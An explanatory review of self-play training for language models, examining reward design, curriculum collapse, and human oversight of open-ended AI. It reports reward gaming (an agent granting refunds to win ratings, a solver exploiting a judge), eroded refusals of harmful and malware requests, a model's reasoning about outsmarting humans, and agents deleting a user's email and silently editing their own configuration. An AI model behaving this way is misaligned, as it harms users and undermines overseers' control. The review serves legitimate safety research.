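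To write a deduction or abduction problem, the proposer receives six earlier problems, picked at random from an archive, and an instruction to produce something different. Python runs the new program on its input. If the program runs without errors, uses no forbidden modules and gives the same output twice, that output becomes the correct answer and the problem enters the archive. For an induction problem, the proposer takes a program from the archive and writes new inputs and a message. The solver attempts the problems, Python checks its answers, and training adjusts the model using the rewards from both roles.

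Running each program twice screens out programs that depend on chance, such as coin flips. The archive keeps every valid problem, even if the proposer got no reward for it. The reward therefore only changes what the model tends to write next, whereas the rules of MAP-Elites decide what stays in the archive.

### Why the reward favours hard problems

To score a new problem, the system has the solver attempt it eight times. If $p$ is the success rate, the proposer's reward is

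$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1,\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table compares this reward with the learnability score of Foster and colleagues, $p(1-p)$.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Proposer's reward | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues write that the reward is highest for tasks of moderate difficulty, where the solver occasionally succeeds. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved four times in eight earns 0.5. The learnability score ranks the second problem higher.

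Luck softens this preference, because the solver will often fail a very hard problem eight times out of eight, and then the proposer earns nothing. If each attempt has the same independent chance $q$ of succeeding, the average reward is

$$(1-q)-(1-q)^8,$$

where the second term removes the cases with no success. This average is highest, at about 0.65, when $q$ is about 26%. It is only 0.07 when $q$ is 1%. On average, then, the proposer earns most from problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, which is closer to the paper's description. The peak depends on the number of attempts, though, and with 64 attempts it would move to about 6%. The number of attempts looks like a question of computing cost, but it also affects how difficult the problems should be.

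Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's aim as maximising learning progress, but the formula uses only the current success rate, not how that rate has changed.

### What people decided beforehand

The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers to practice problems. Zhao and colleagues still made many of the decisions about what the model would practise. They wrote the reward formula, which the model could not change. They chose Python, which restricts the system to problems whose answers a computer can check. They also chose the three types of problem. They tried a fourth, in which the solver had to predict what error a faulty program would produce, but dropped it because it used more computing power without noticeably improving test scores.

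The proposer's instructions specify much of what counts as a worthwhile problem. They describe each problem as an "I.Q. test" and call for programs that require long, multi-step reasoning. They suggest features such as trees, graphs and recursion, and require each program to differ enough from the examples. The forbidden modules include those for random numbers, dates and hashing, which scrambles data so that it is practically impossible to recover.

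Zhao and colleagues supplied only one starting program, which returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. In a side experiment, they filled the initial archive with problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Coding scores rose faster at first but levelled off at roughly the same value, and mathematics scores ended up lower.

The largest human contribution is probably the base model, the language model from which training starts. Zhao and colleagues mainly used versions of Qwen2.5, which had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each without any examples, and the models covered markedly different subjects. DeepSeek-V4 produced an estimated 12 distinct kinds of request. The estimate rose to about 29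 when the proposer could draw on a full set of 175 sample tasks. These were general requests rather than Python puzzles, but the results suggest that a proposer without examples relies on patterns from its earlier training.

### Better scores, mostly without a trained proposer

Zhao and colleagues found that the training improved the models' average scores across three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, all written by people. The coding version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters rose from an average of 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6%. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9% to 39.1% even though the model had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. A version based on Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained only 3.2 points.

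The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8% |
| Full system | 46.8% |
| Proposer not trained | 45.4% |
| Proposer sees no earlier problems | 43.8% |
| No induction problems | 43.8% |
| Deduction problems only | 43.3% |

When the proposer was not trained, the model still wrote the problems but received no reward for writing good ones. It kept 5.6 of the 7 points gained by the full system. The reward formula determines which problems count as worth setting, yet it contributed less than the researchers' choice of problem types. These are single scores for one model, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

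### Later problems were harder

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the same system on the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter coding versions of Qwen2.5. To see whether the problems changed, they collected 800 deduction problems from different stages of training and had the 7-billion-parameter model, both before and after training, attempt each one eight times. Problems from later in training were harder to solve and drew longer answers. Because the same two models attempted problems from every stage, the difference must come from the problems.

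Harder problems aren't necessarily more instructive. Zhao and colleagues compared the proposer's programs with programs the solver wrote to do the same job. The proposer's were slightly more complex on average, and the researchers conclude that the proposer often made code look more convoluted than it needed to be. A convoluted program can lower the solver's success rate, and so earn the proposer a higher reward, without containing a new idea.

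Chae and colleagues also tried a reward that favors problems of medium difficulty, peaking when the solver succeeds half the time, as in R-Zero, a related system. A problem solved in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.25, and one solved in four of eight gets 1. Accuracy at the end of training was 2% lower than with the original formula.

Other results suggest a limit on what the model can learn by setting its own problems. The trained models did better than the originals when each had only a few attempts at a test problem. With many attempts, the originals caught up and moved slightly ahead, although that difference could be chance. Training seems to have made the models more likely to produce answers they could already reach, rather than teaching them to solve new kinds of problem. The models' output also became more predictable during training, which may affect how varied their problems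 remain.

### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, the Llama version was planning a new problem in the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. It set out to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function whose output would be extremely difficult to work out. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and cite it as a reason why such systems still need oversight.

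Much of the passage restates the assignment. The researchers asked the proposer for an I.Q. test that would be hard for a "test subject" and set a higher reward for problems the solver usually fails, so the aim of outsmarting whoever attempts the problem came from them. The remark about less intelligent humans goes beyond the instructions, but the model then wrote a puzzle and took no action against people.

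Zhao and colleagues say that the Llama version "occasionally" produced worrying reasoning and that they saw "several instances". They print one and give no count, so the rate could be one response in a hundred or one in a million. They also don't report giving the same instructions to the original model, Llama-3.1-8B. That base model hasn't been trained to act as a polite assistant and can imitate any kind of writing in its training data, including the speech of boastful villains, so it might have written the same passage before self-play began.

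One example shows that text like this can appear during training. To show that training caused it, researchers would need to sample many responses from the original model and from later stages of training, and check whether such passages became more common. This is worth checking because the reward depends on the problem and its format, not on what the model writes while planning. If boasting happened to accompany harder problems, training could reinforce the boasting too.

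### Fewer refusals after training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested systematically for safety problems instead of relying on a striking example. They compared each of four models that Zhao and colleagues had released with the model it started from. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench about 21,000. For these three benchmarks, the table shows the percentage of responses that an automated judge considered safe. RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests to write malicious software, and the table shows how often the two coding models refused.

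| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. The drop was largest for malicious software, where the smaller coding model went from refusing about 50 of the 160 requests to just one. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

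They describe this as an erosion of the models' safety alignment, but the starting models were base models, which developers had not trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Even before self-play, the coding models failed to refuse about two-thirds of requests for malicious software. Any caution they had probably came from their original training text.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) later used more suitable starting points: instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families that at first refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. It trained them for 500 steps with Absolute Zero or another self-training method, EVOL-RL. The refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and settled at about 70% to 75%. This is much stronger evidence that self-training can undo deliberate safety training. The decline was similar under both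 methods, so it probably doesn't depend on Absolute Zero's reward formula.

Harmful practice material doesn't seem to have caused the loss. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions the 7-billion-parameter coding model had generated and found only ordinary coding tasks. They then trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate the correct solutions, without self-play. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than the fall to 63.5% after self-play. Shao and colleagues did not use Absolute Zero's training method on problems chosen by people, so we can't tell from their results whether letting a model choose its own problems makes the loss any worse.

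They suggest that safety training is often shallow, so later training for ability can easily overwrite it. The rewards in Absolute Zero also do nothing to preserve refusals. A solver that declines to answer loses at least half a point, and no problem in the curriculum calls for declining. Zhao and colleagues also left out a common penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour.

Some of the damage was easy to repair. Shao and colleagues trained the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour after self-play, and its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%. They consider this insufficient because the score is still below the original 64%, though the difference is only five requests out of 400. They also note that the repair needs outside data and human supervision, which self-play was supposed to make unnecessary.

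### Losing caution and gaining a goal

Tests made up of harmful requests can detect when a model has stopped refusing, because it will help when a person asks for something harmful. They reveal little about new goals, which would lead a model to pursue something nobody had asked for.

A lower safety score can also reflect greater skill rather than less caution. On HEx-PHI, Shao and colleagues counted a response as safe unless it received the worst of five scores, for complying fully. A model that tried to comply with a harmful request but did it badly could pass, then fail once it became more capable. RedCode-Gen gives clearer evidence of lost refusals, because broken or irrelevant code did not count as a refusal.

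Evidence of a new goal would have to come from tasks where nobody requests harm. For example, the proposer might keep returning to a subject even when other problems earned it more reward. Neither the safety scores nor the "uh-oh moment" provides such evidence. The proposer did write harder problems over time, but its reward encouraged that. Losing refusals is still drift, a change in the system that no person decided on, and it can be dangerous even without a new goal.

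Another experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer to showing a new goal, although it involved no training. They simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of earlier conversations and the ratings customers gave. It behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get more high ratings. In a related test with memories written by the researchers, the agent issued a refund to a customer who had only asked what the exchange policy was.

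Shao and colleagues call this goal drift. But in the related test, the agent's instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so it had found a bad way to pursue the goal it was given. Telling agents to treat their memories as reference material and decide for themselves reduced such decisions from 71.8% to 51.4% of cases, on average across several models and kinds of work.

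## R-Zero and curriculum collapse: how self-generated problems narrow

Absolute Zero used Python to compute the correct answer to every problem. Mathematics questions written in ordinary language usually can't be checked this way. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) instead used the solver's own answers to decide both what the correct answer was and how good the question was. In systems like this, the proposer often settles on a few templates and repeats them with small changes, a failure known as curriculum collapse.

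### A vote in place of an answer key

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. In the first half of each round, the proposer writes mathematics questions and the solver, which does not change during this stage, answers each one ten times. The program treats the most frequent answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is

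$$r = 1-2\,\bigl|\hat p-\tfrac12\bigr|,$$

minus a penalty for repetition. Ten identical answers earn nothing, seven matching answers earn 0.6, and five earn the maximum of 1. The proposer therefore does best when it divides the solver.

In the second half, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these and earns a point each time it gives the majority answer.

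R-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.9%. With an untrained proposer, the score reached only 45.0%, so rewarding good questions mattered more than it had in Absolute Zero. The 8-billion-parameter model made most of its gain without that reward, rising from 48.6% to 52.1% with an untrained proposer and to 53.7% with a trained one.

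Every model Huang and colleagues trained improved at first, then got worse as training continued. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after the third.

### Why an ambiguous question can earn as much as a deep one

The reward depends only on how much the solver's answers agree, not on why they differ. Suppose a question needs a clever argument, and in ten attempts the solver finds it five times and makes five different mistakes. Half the answers match, so the proposer earns a reward of 1.

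*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) includes a question from a rerun of R-Zero. A farmer has a field 30 metres long and 20 metres wide, and plants apple trees in rows 5 metres apart, with three trees in each row. How many trees fit? The question doesn't specify which way the rows run or whether a row can stand on the edge of the field, so there could be four, five, six or seven rows, giving 12, 15, 18 or 21 trees. If five attempts answer 18 and the rest are divided among the other numbers, this question also gets a reward of 1, and the solver then trains on 18 as if it were the only correct answer.

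The vote can also go wrong on a clear question. If five attempts make the same mistake and three are right, the mistake becomes the label, and training rewards the solver for repeating it. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, 79% of the majority answers were correct in the first round, and this share fell as the questions became harder.

Very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed, which is one reason Huang and colleagues discard questions with fewer than three matching answers. When they removed the filter, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2% to 26.7%. But the filter catches only questions whose answers scatter widely. A question with two or three plausible readings can easily fall in the middle of the permitted range of agreement, where the reward is highest.

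Dineen and colleagues contrast this with self-play in games. To challenge its opponent, a chess program has to find a position that is difficult under the rules of chess. No comparable rules determine whether a question in English is difficult, so a proposer can make the solver's answers disagree without having learned anything about what makes mathematics hard.

### Most of the narrowing happens in one round

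If a question about a farmer's field earns an above-average reward, such questions make up a larger share of the proposer's next batch. A topic the proposer never tries earns no reward, so training does not push the proposer toward it.

R-Zero's repetition penalty is meant to counteract this narrowing. It groups questions within a batch that share many word sequences, then lowers each question's reward by its group's fraction of the batch. If four questions in a batch of 16 are near-duplicates, each loses 0.25. The penalty doesn't count repeats from earlier batches, and a proposer can avoid it by rewording the same problem.

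Dineen and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Their only change was to train the solver on the proposer's answer instead of the majority answer. Most of the change in the questions came between the first and second rounds. The paper's "mean difficulty" measure rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the larger one. The paper compares these figures with the solver's upper accuracy limit of 0.7 and describes the collapsed curriculum as trivially easy, so a higher number seems to mean that more of the solver's answers agreed, not that the questions were harder.

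The proposer was instructed to write competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. By the fifth round, it was writing questions like how many batches Sarah needs to bake 60 cookies if each batch uses all five of her trays and each tray holds 12 cookies, to which the answer is one.

Under the formula that Dineen and colleagues used, a question on which 92% of answers agree earns nothing. In the last round, only 6.4% of the questions written for the larger model fell in the range that earns a reward. These figures don't quite fit the usual explanation that a proposer settles on templates because they reliably earn reward. The proposer may have settled on templates that once made the solver's answers disagree, and kept using them after the solver improved.

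Self-BLEU, a common measure of how many word sequences the questions in a set share, hardly changed from the first round to the last, so it did not reveal the problem. The narrowing showed up in the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains by comparing their meanings. For the larger model, the score was 40.0 for the first round and 42.2 for all five rounds pooled, so four more rounds of questions added about two new kinds.

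The proposer's answers also got worse. GPT-4.1-mini solved the questions independently, and its answers matched the proposer's on 81% of them in the first round, 46% in the second and 38% in the fifth. In one question, Sophie buys 126 seeds, plants 34 on Saturday and 58 on Sunday, and has to work out how many are left. The proposer's answer was 92, because it subtracted only Saturday's seeds. All ten of the solver's attempts gave the correct answer, 34.

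### Three reruns that narrowed in different ways

Two other groups reran R-Zero and also found that its questions narrowed, but not towards simple sums about baking. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorted questions into 128 topics by meaning. The untrained model's questions covered 89 of these and R-Zero's covered 65. More than a third of R-Zero's questions fell into a single topic, which consisted almost entirely of one problem repeated with different polynomials: find the smallest $n$ for which a certain polynomial of degree $n$ is divisible by another.

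Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found that the questions became longer during training. The variety of two-word sequences fell by almost half in the first 50 training steps, then recovered, mainly because longer questions contain more different word pairs. Later questions were also harder for the original 8-billion-parameter model, which made more errors on them when graded against answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers attribute this to the questions' wordiness, not to a need for deeper reasoning.

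These groups used different settings, which may explain why one proposer ended up with easy questions and another with long ones. For example, Dineen's experiments used batches of 16 questions and Yu's used 512. The same reward formula led to questions about baking, questions about polynomials or long-winded questions, though its designers had asked for none of these.

### Blocking random words

To counter this narrowing, Dineen and colleagues first made the proposer choose its words more randomly, but it could no longer produce enough valid questions to fill a batch, and the system broke down in the first round. They then turned to what they call vocabulary dropout. For each batch, the program picks a new random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens and stops the proposer from using them, except for a few it needs for formatting.

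Suppose the proposer often opens its problems with a farmer and a rectangular field. The token for "farmer" will be missing in some batches, and the token for "field" in others. The proposer can write around any one missing token, but no fixed replacement will always work, because it may be missing in a later batch. The solver can always use its full vocabulary.

The table shows the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after five rounds.

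| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | 15% of tokens blocked | 25% of tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.1% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 38.9% | 39.4% | 41.1% | 43.8% |

When a quarter of the tokens were blocked, the larger model scored 4.4 points higher than with ordinary R-Zero, while the smaller one scored 1.8 points lower. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to express the same thing, so it can work around the blocked tokens more easily.

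Over four-fifths of the 4.4-point gain came from three tests with only 30 or 40 questions each, where a couple of extra correct answers can move the score by several points. The larger model also improved from 23.1% to 27.7% on a test of 910 olympiad problems, which is firmer evidence. It did slightly worse on a set of 500 competition problems.

In a separate test of the questions themselves, the researchers trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on the final questions from the larger model's runs, keeping only those whose answers GPT-5-mini could confirm. The model scored 41.3% after training on the masked proposer's questions and 38.2% after training on ordinary R-Zero's. It scored 30.1% without this training, so even the narrow set from ordinary R-Zero raised its score by 8.1 points.

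Blocking words made the questions more varied but less reliable. In the last round with the larger model, 1,408 questions fell in the right range of difficulty, compared with 510 without blocking. GPT-4.1-mini judged that 79% of them had a definite answer, compared with 91% without blocking, and that the proposer had answered 23% correctly, compared with 32%. Blocking still produced twice as many questions with correct answers, 325 compared with 163. Wrong answers seem to have been a bigger problem than ambiguity, since most questions had a definite answer that the proposer got wrong.

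The mask contains no information about mathematics. It pushes the proposer away from its usual problems in a random direction, so it can't steer the proposer towards number theory rather than another word problem about cookies.

### Prism rewards neglected topics

Mishra chose the direction deliberately. Prism, the method the paper proposes, keeps a running count $n_c$ of how many questions the proposer has written on each topic $c$, and gives a larger reward for topics it has neglected. The counts carry over from one round to the next, which gives Prism the memory that R-Zero's repetition penalty lacks. The reward for a question is

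$$r=\underbrace{\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\frac{|p-0.75|}{0.4}\Bigr)}_{\text{difficulty}}\times\underbrace{\bigl(1+5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\bigr)}_{\text{rarity}},$$

where $p$ is the share of the solver's answers that agree and $\bar n$ is the average count over all topics. If $p$ is below 0.5 or above 0.9, the reward is zero.

| Agreement among answers | Earlier questions on the topic | Difficulty | Rarity | Reward |
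|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | none | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | average number | 1 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 75% | five times the average | 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 50% | none | 0.375 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 40% | none | 0 | 6 | 0 |

At the ideal difficulty, a question scores 6 units if its topic is untouched and about 2.8 if its topic has had an average number of visits. Because the program multiplies the difficulty and rarity scores, a question that is much too hard or much too easy scores low however rare its topic is. The difficulty score peaks at 75% agreement, compared with 50% in R-Zero. This probably also rules out some ambiguous questions, because a question with several plausible readings is less likely to get the same answer three times out of four.

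Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 topics. Its solver scored 81.0% on 500 competition problems, compared with 79.6% for R-Zero, and did better than R-Zero on all seven tests in the paper.

There are reasons to treat these gains cautiously. The difference on the 500 problems is seven questions. With the weight on rarity set to 1, 3 or 8 instead of 5, the score ranged from 78.3% to 79.8%, so most of the advantage depends on a setting that was tuned on the same test. The paper describes its R-Zero scores as coming from a new run under matching conditions, but all seven scores match those Huang and colleagues had published to two decimal places. The same program both rewarded coverage and measured it, using the same 128 topics and embedding model. Mishra acknowledges that an independent measure would be more convincing.

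Prism's topics come from problems written by people. Before training, it grouped about 12,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset into 128 clusters by meaning. Mishra accepts that the method therefore needs some human data. The topics never change during training. A question unlike anything in MATH still goes to the closest cluster, and it may receive little reward if that cluster is already full. Prism therefore has the same limitation as the fixed grid in MAP-Elites. It spreads the proposer's questions across subjects that people already set in competitions.

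### R-Few puts human examples in the prompt

Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, uses human questions more directly. Each time the proposer writes a question, R-Few gives it between zero and five human-written examples. It draws them at random from a small part of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. When it draws none, the proposer works much as it does in R-Zero.

With 5% of WebInstruct, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. R-Zero reached 53.7%, and a model trained on the whole collection reached 56.0%. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7%, above the 48.2% it reached with R-Zero but well below the 54.3% it reached with the full collection. The length and variety of the questions stayed roughly stable during training.

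The "few" human questions still number about 11,600, or 5% of the collection. The solver also trained on them and earned extra reward for answering them correctly. Some of the improvement over R-Zero may therefore have come from practising on good questions with reliable answers, rather than from better questions written by the proposer.

The choice of examples gave people some influence over what the model learned. When Yu and colleagues drew the examples from a single subject, the model tended to improve most in that subject. Mathematics examples helped broadly, and business examples helped with economics. Choosing examples gives people more control than blocking words, which makes the questions more varied but doesn't determine their subject. But it also ties the proposer more closely to what people have already asked.

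### J-Zero trains the judge as well

A vote works only when answers can match exactly, and ten good resignation letters will all be different. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a judge, a reward model that scores each answer between 0 and 1. The proposer gets more reward when the solver's answers score low, and the solver gets more when they score high. The solver then trains on the proposed tasks where its scores vary most.

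A fixed judge limits this kind of training. Once the solver's answers are better than the judge can tell apart, the scores stop guiding it, and it may learn to exploit the judge's quirks, as the model in Lee and colleagues' experiment appeared to do. J-Zero therefore trains the judge in every round too. If the judge chose its own training examples, it would only reinforce its existing opinions, so Chu and colleagues looked for pairs of answers where they could assume which one was better without asking it:

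- The solver and the proposer both answer the same task. The solver's answer counts as better, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- The solver answers a task in one go. It also answers three to five smaller parts of the task separately, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better.

If $J$ is the judge's raw score, $y^+$ the supposedly better answer to task $x$ and $y^-$ the worse one, training reduces

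$$-\log \sigma\bigl(J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the judge scores the better answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores in the right direction.

The assumptions behind these pairs did not always hold. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from outside the system, compare the answers without seeing J-Zero's rankings. It chose the solver's answer over the proposer's in 88% of cases in the first round and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both. It chose the combined answer in only 21% of cases at first. By that standard, about four-fifths of the pairs with combined answers, which made up half of the judge's training data, initially trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. Opus chose the combined answer in more than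 50% of cases in the fourth round and in 70% to 80% later, presumably because the solver had become good enough at the parts for dividing the task to improve the answer.

The judge's training still seems to have helped. With the 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero improved for ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. J-Zero's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended writing and advice. With a judge that never changed, the scores rose at a similar rate for about three rounds, then levelled off and ended at 52.7 and 16.4. Other language models scored the open-ended tests, so people might not prefer the new answers by the same margin.

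### What still ties J-Zero to human judgment

J-Zero's judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model whose developers had trained it on preferences that people and AI systems curated together. So although the paper's title includes the words "from Zero Data", human opinions about good answers were already built into the standard that J-Zero went on to adjust.

Chu and colleagues also told the proposer to write tasks that "a real user might ask a capable assistant". Their instructions list suitable subjects, such as emails, travel plans and stories, and limit mathematics to about one task in six. The two worked examples are a resignation email and an explanation of a technical method for a software engineer. The researchers also decided that an answer built from parts should count as better, and they chose the benchmarks that determined when training stopped. Once the average on either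 the checkable or the open-ended tests began to fall, they went back to the version before the decline.

All of these influences except the last were in place before the first round. During training, nobody rated an answer or checked whether the judge's decisions still matched people's. The closest check is RM-Bench, a separate test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over ten rounds. Most of the improvement came on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, so the judge had become less swayed by style. Its accuracy on safety questions stayed at almost 99%. Training does not seem to have moved this judge away from its initial preferences.

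### Narrower questions without a new goal

The reruns of R-Zero are good evidence that self-generated problems can narrow without anyone deciding that they should. The designers wanted varied, difficult mathematics, but the systems moved towards problems about cookies or polynomial division. Meanwhile, wrong answers made up a growing share of what the solver learned from. The experiments did not measure the loss of refusals, a separate change that Shao and colleagues found after training with Absolute Zero.

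They also don't show that a proposer had acquired a goal of its own, since writing hundreds of questions about dividing polynomials could be a habit left over from past rewards. Prism's results fit that explanation, because a different reward led to much more varied questions. But Prism's proposer had that reward from the start, and each round began with a fresh copy of the solver, so the proposer had no old habit to unlearn. A better test would be to take the proposer from the end of an R-Zero run, switch it to Prism's reward, and count how many batches it needed to move away from its most common topic. The seed and cookie questions, most of which earned no reward, suggest that a habit may last for at least a few rounds after the reward that created it is gone.

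J-Zero can drift in a different way because its standard changes, whereas anyone can check R-Zero's questions against a fixed formula. If J-Zero's judge gradually began to reward the wrong answers, the scores it gave would keep rising as the solver learned to produce them. An outside test such as RM-Bench could expose the change, but only for the kinds of answer its human designers included.

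## Proposals for keeping people in charge of the direction

An outside test can show that a system has drifted, but people then need a way to steer it back. Three papers, from 2020, 2024 and 2026, discuss how people might do this, each with a more specific proposal than the one before.

### Setting incentives instead of goals

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended systems are hard to control because designers influence the results only indirectly. A designer can reward accuracy directly when training a classifier, but one who wants an open-ended search to produce intelligence has to reward something else, such as novelty or survival, and hope that intelligence results. The agents that emerge may also pursue aims that differ from what was rewarded, just as evolution selected for survival and reproduction but produced people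 who use birth control.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't think this is always bad. Much of what people value, including love and justice, exists because people pursue more than reproduction. But it makes the designer's job more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The second would probably make slow progress, while the first might also discover and publish new weapons. The paper offers few confident recommendations about where to settle between them. Instead it proposes experiments:

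- Run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random choices. If they end up far apart, the starting conditions give people little control over the outcome.
- Train a controller that receives an exact statement of the desired outcome and sets the search's incentives. This would show whether steering is possible at all when nobody has to struggle to put the goal into words.
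- Find out which kinds of human input have the most effect, since people cannot judge everything.

The R-Zero reruns, which narrowed in different ways, are relevant to the first experiment, although their settings also differed. Evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did serious ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve.

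### Bringing the observer along

Hughes and colleagues make human understanding a requirement. If people can no longer follow what a system produces, its output is not learnable for them, so under the paper's definition the system is no longer open-ended for them. Any system worth building should therefore "bring human observers along with it". It might do this by automatically explaining its behaviour or by being designed to teach.

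Their example of an open-ended system that people can learn from is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It kept finding strategies that experts did not expect, and people could improve their results against it by studying how it played. Go players can check what they have learned by playing another game, but someone trying to learn from a machine's research ideas has no such quick test.

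People can understand a system and still be unable to direct it. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system free to explore all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems. People also can't ask for a discovery they don't know exists, so the system should report unexpected and possibly important results without being asked. It needs another interestingness criterion to decide what to report. If the same proxy observer chooses both the tasks and the reports, people may never hear about whatever it overlooks. According to Hughes and colleagues, how to steer a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

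This argument gives builders a reason to care whether people understand a system, because one that nobody understands is less useful as well as less safe. But a system can keep running after it stops meeting a definition. Also, learnability is about prediction, and someone could learn to predict a system's designs without recognising which of them are dangerous.

### Why one approval does not cover later products

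Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, consider what happens after someone has inspected a system and approved it. Let $M_t$ be the observer's model of the system at time $t$, and let $A_{t'}$ be something the system makes later. The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t,A_{t'})$ measures how badly that observer would judge the artifact to fit human values. An artifact passes if its expected loss is at most some limit $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

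$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t,A_{t'})]\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(M_t,A_{t^*})]>\epsilon.$$

One artifact can be within the limit on expected loss while a later one exceeds it, so approving the first gives no assurance about the second. For example, if the limit is 0.1, next month's artifact might have an expected loss of 0.04 and next year's 0.3.

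Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that this does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because the conclusion also requires a notion of alignment with human values. For example, a program that invents ever more surprising logic puzzles could satisfy both conditions of open-endedness while its alignment loss stayed at zero. Conversely, a program that prints a cake recipe for 99 days and a recipe for poison on the hundredth, exactly as its published schedule says, is not novel but still fails certification.

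To conclude that certification must eventually fail, one has to assume not only that the alignment loss grows with surprise, but also that it grows past the allowed limit. Novelty requires the prediction error to keep rising, but it could go from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on without ever reaching 1. If the alignment loss were always a tenth of the prediction error, it would never exceed 0.1.

The formula therefore describes a danger without showing that it is inevitable. It still supports the practical rule that inspectors should repeat their checks as the system changes. Because both halves of the formula use the observer's knowledge at time $t$, it leaves out cases where people approve an artifact and later learn enough to see that it was harmful.

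Sheth and colleagues cite two reported incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent system. In the first, a user told an agent to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that condenses it dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. In the second, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

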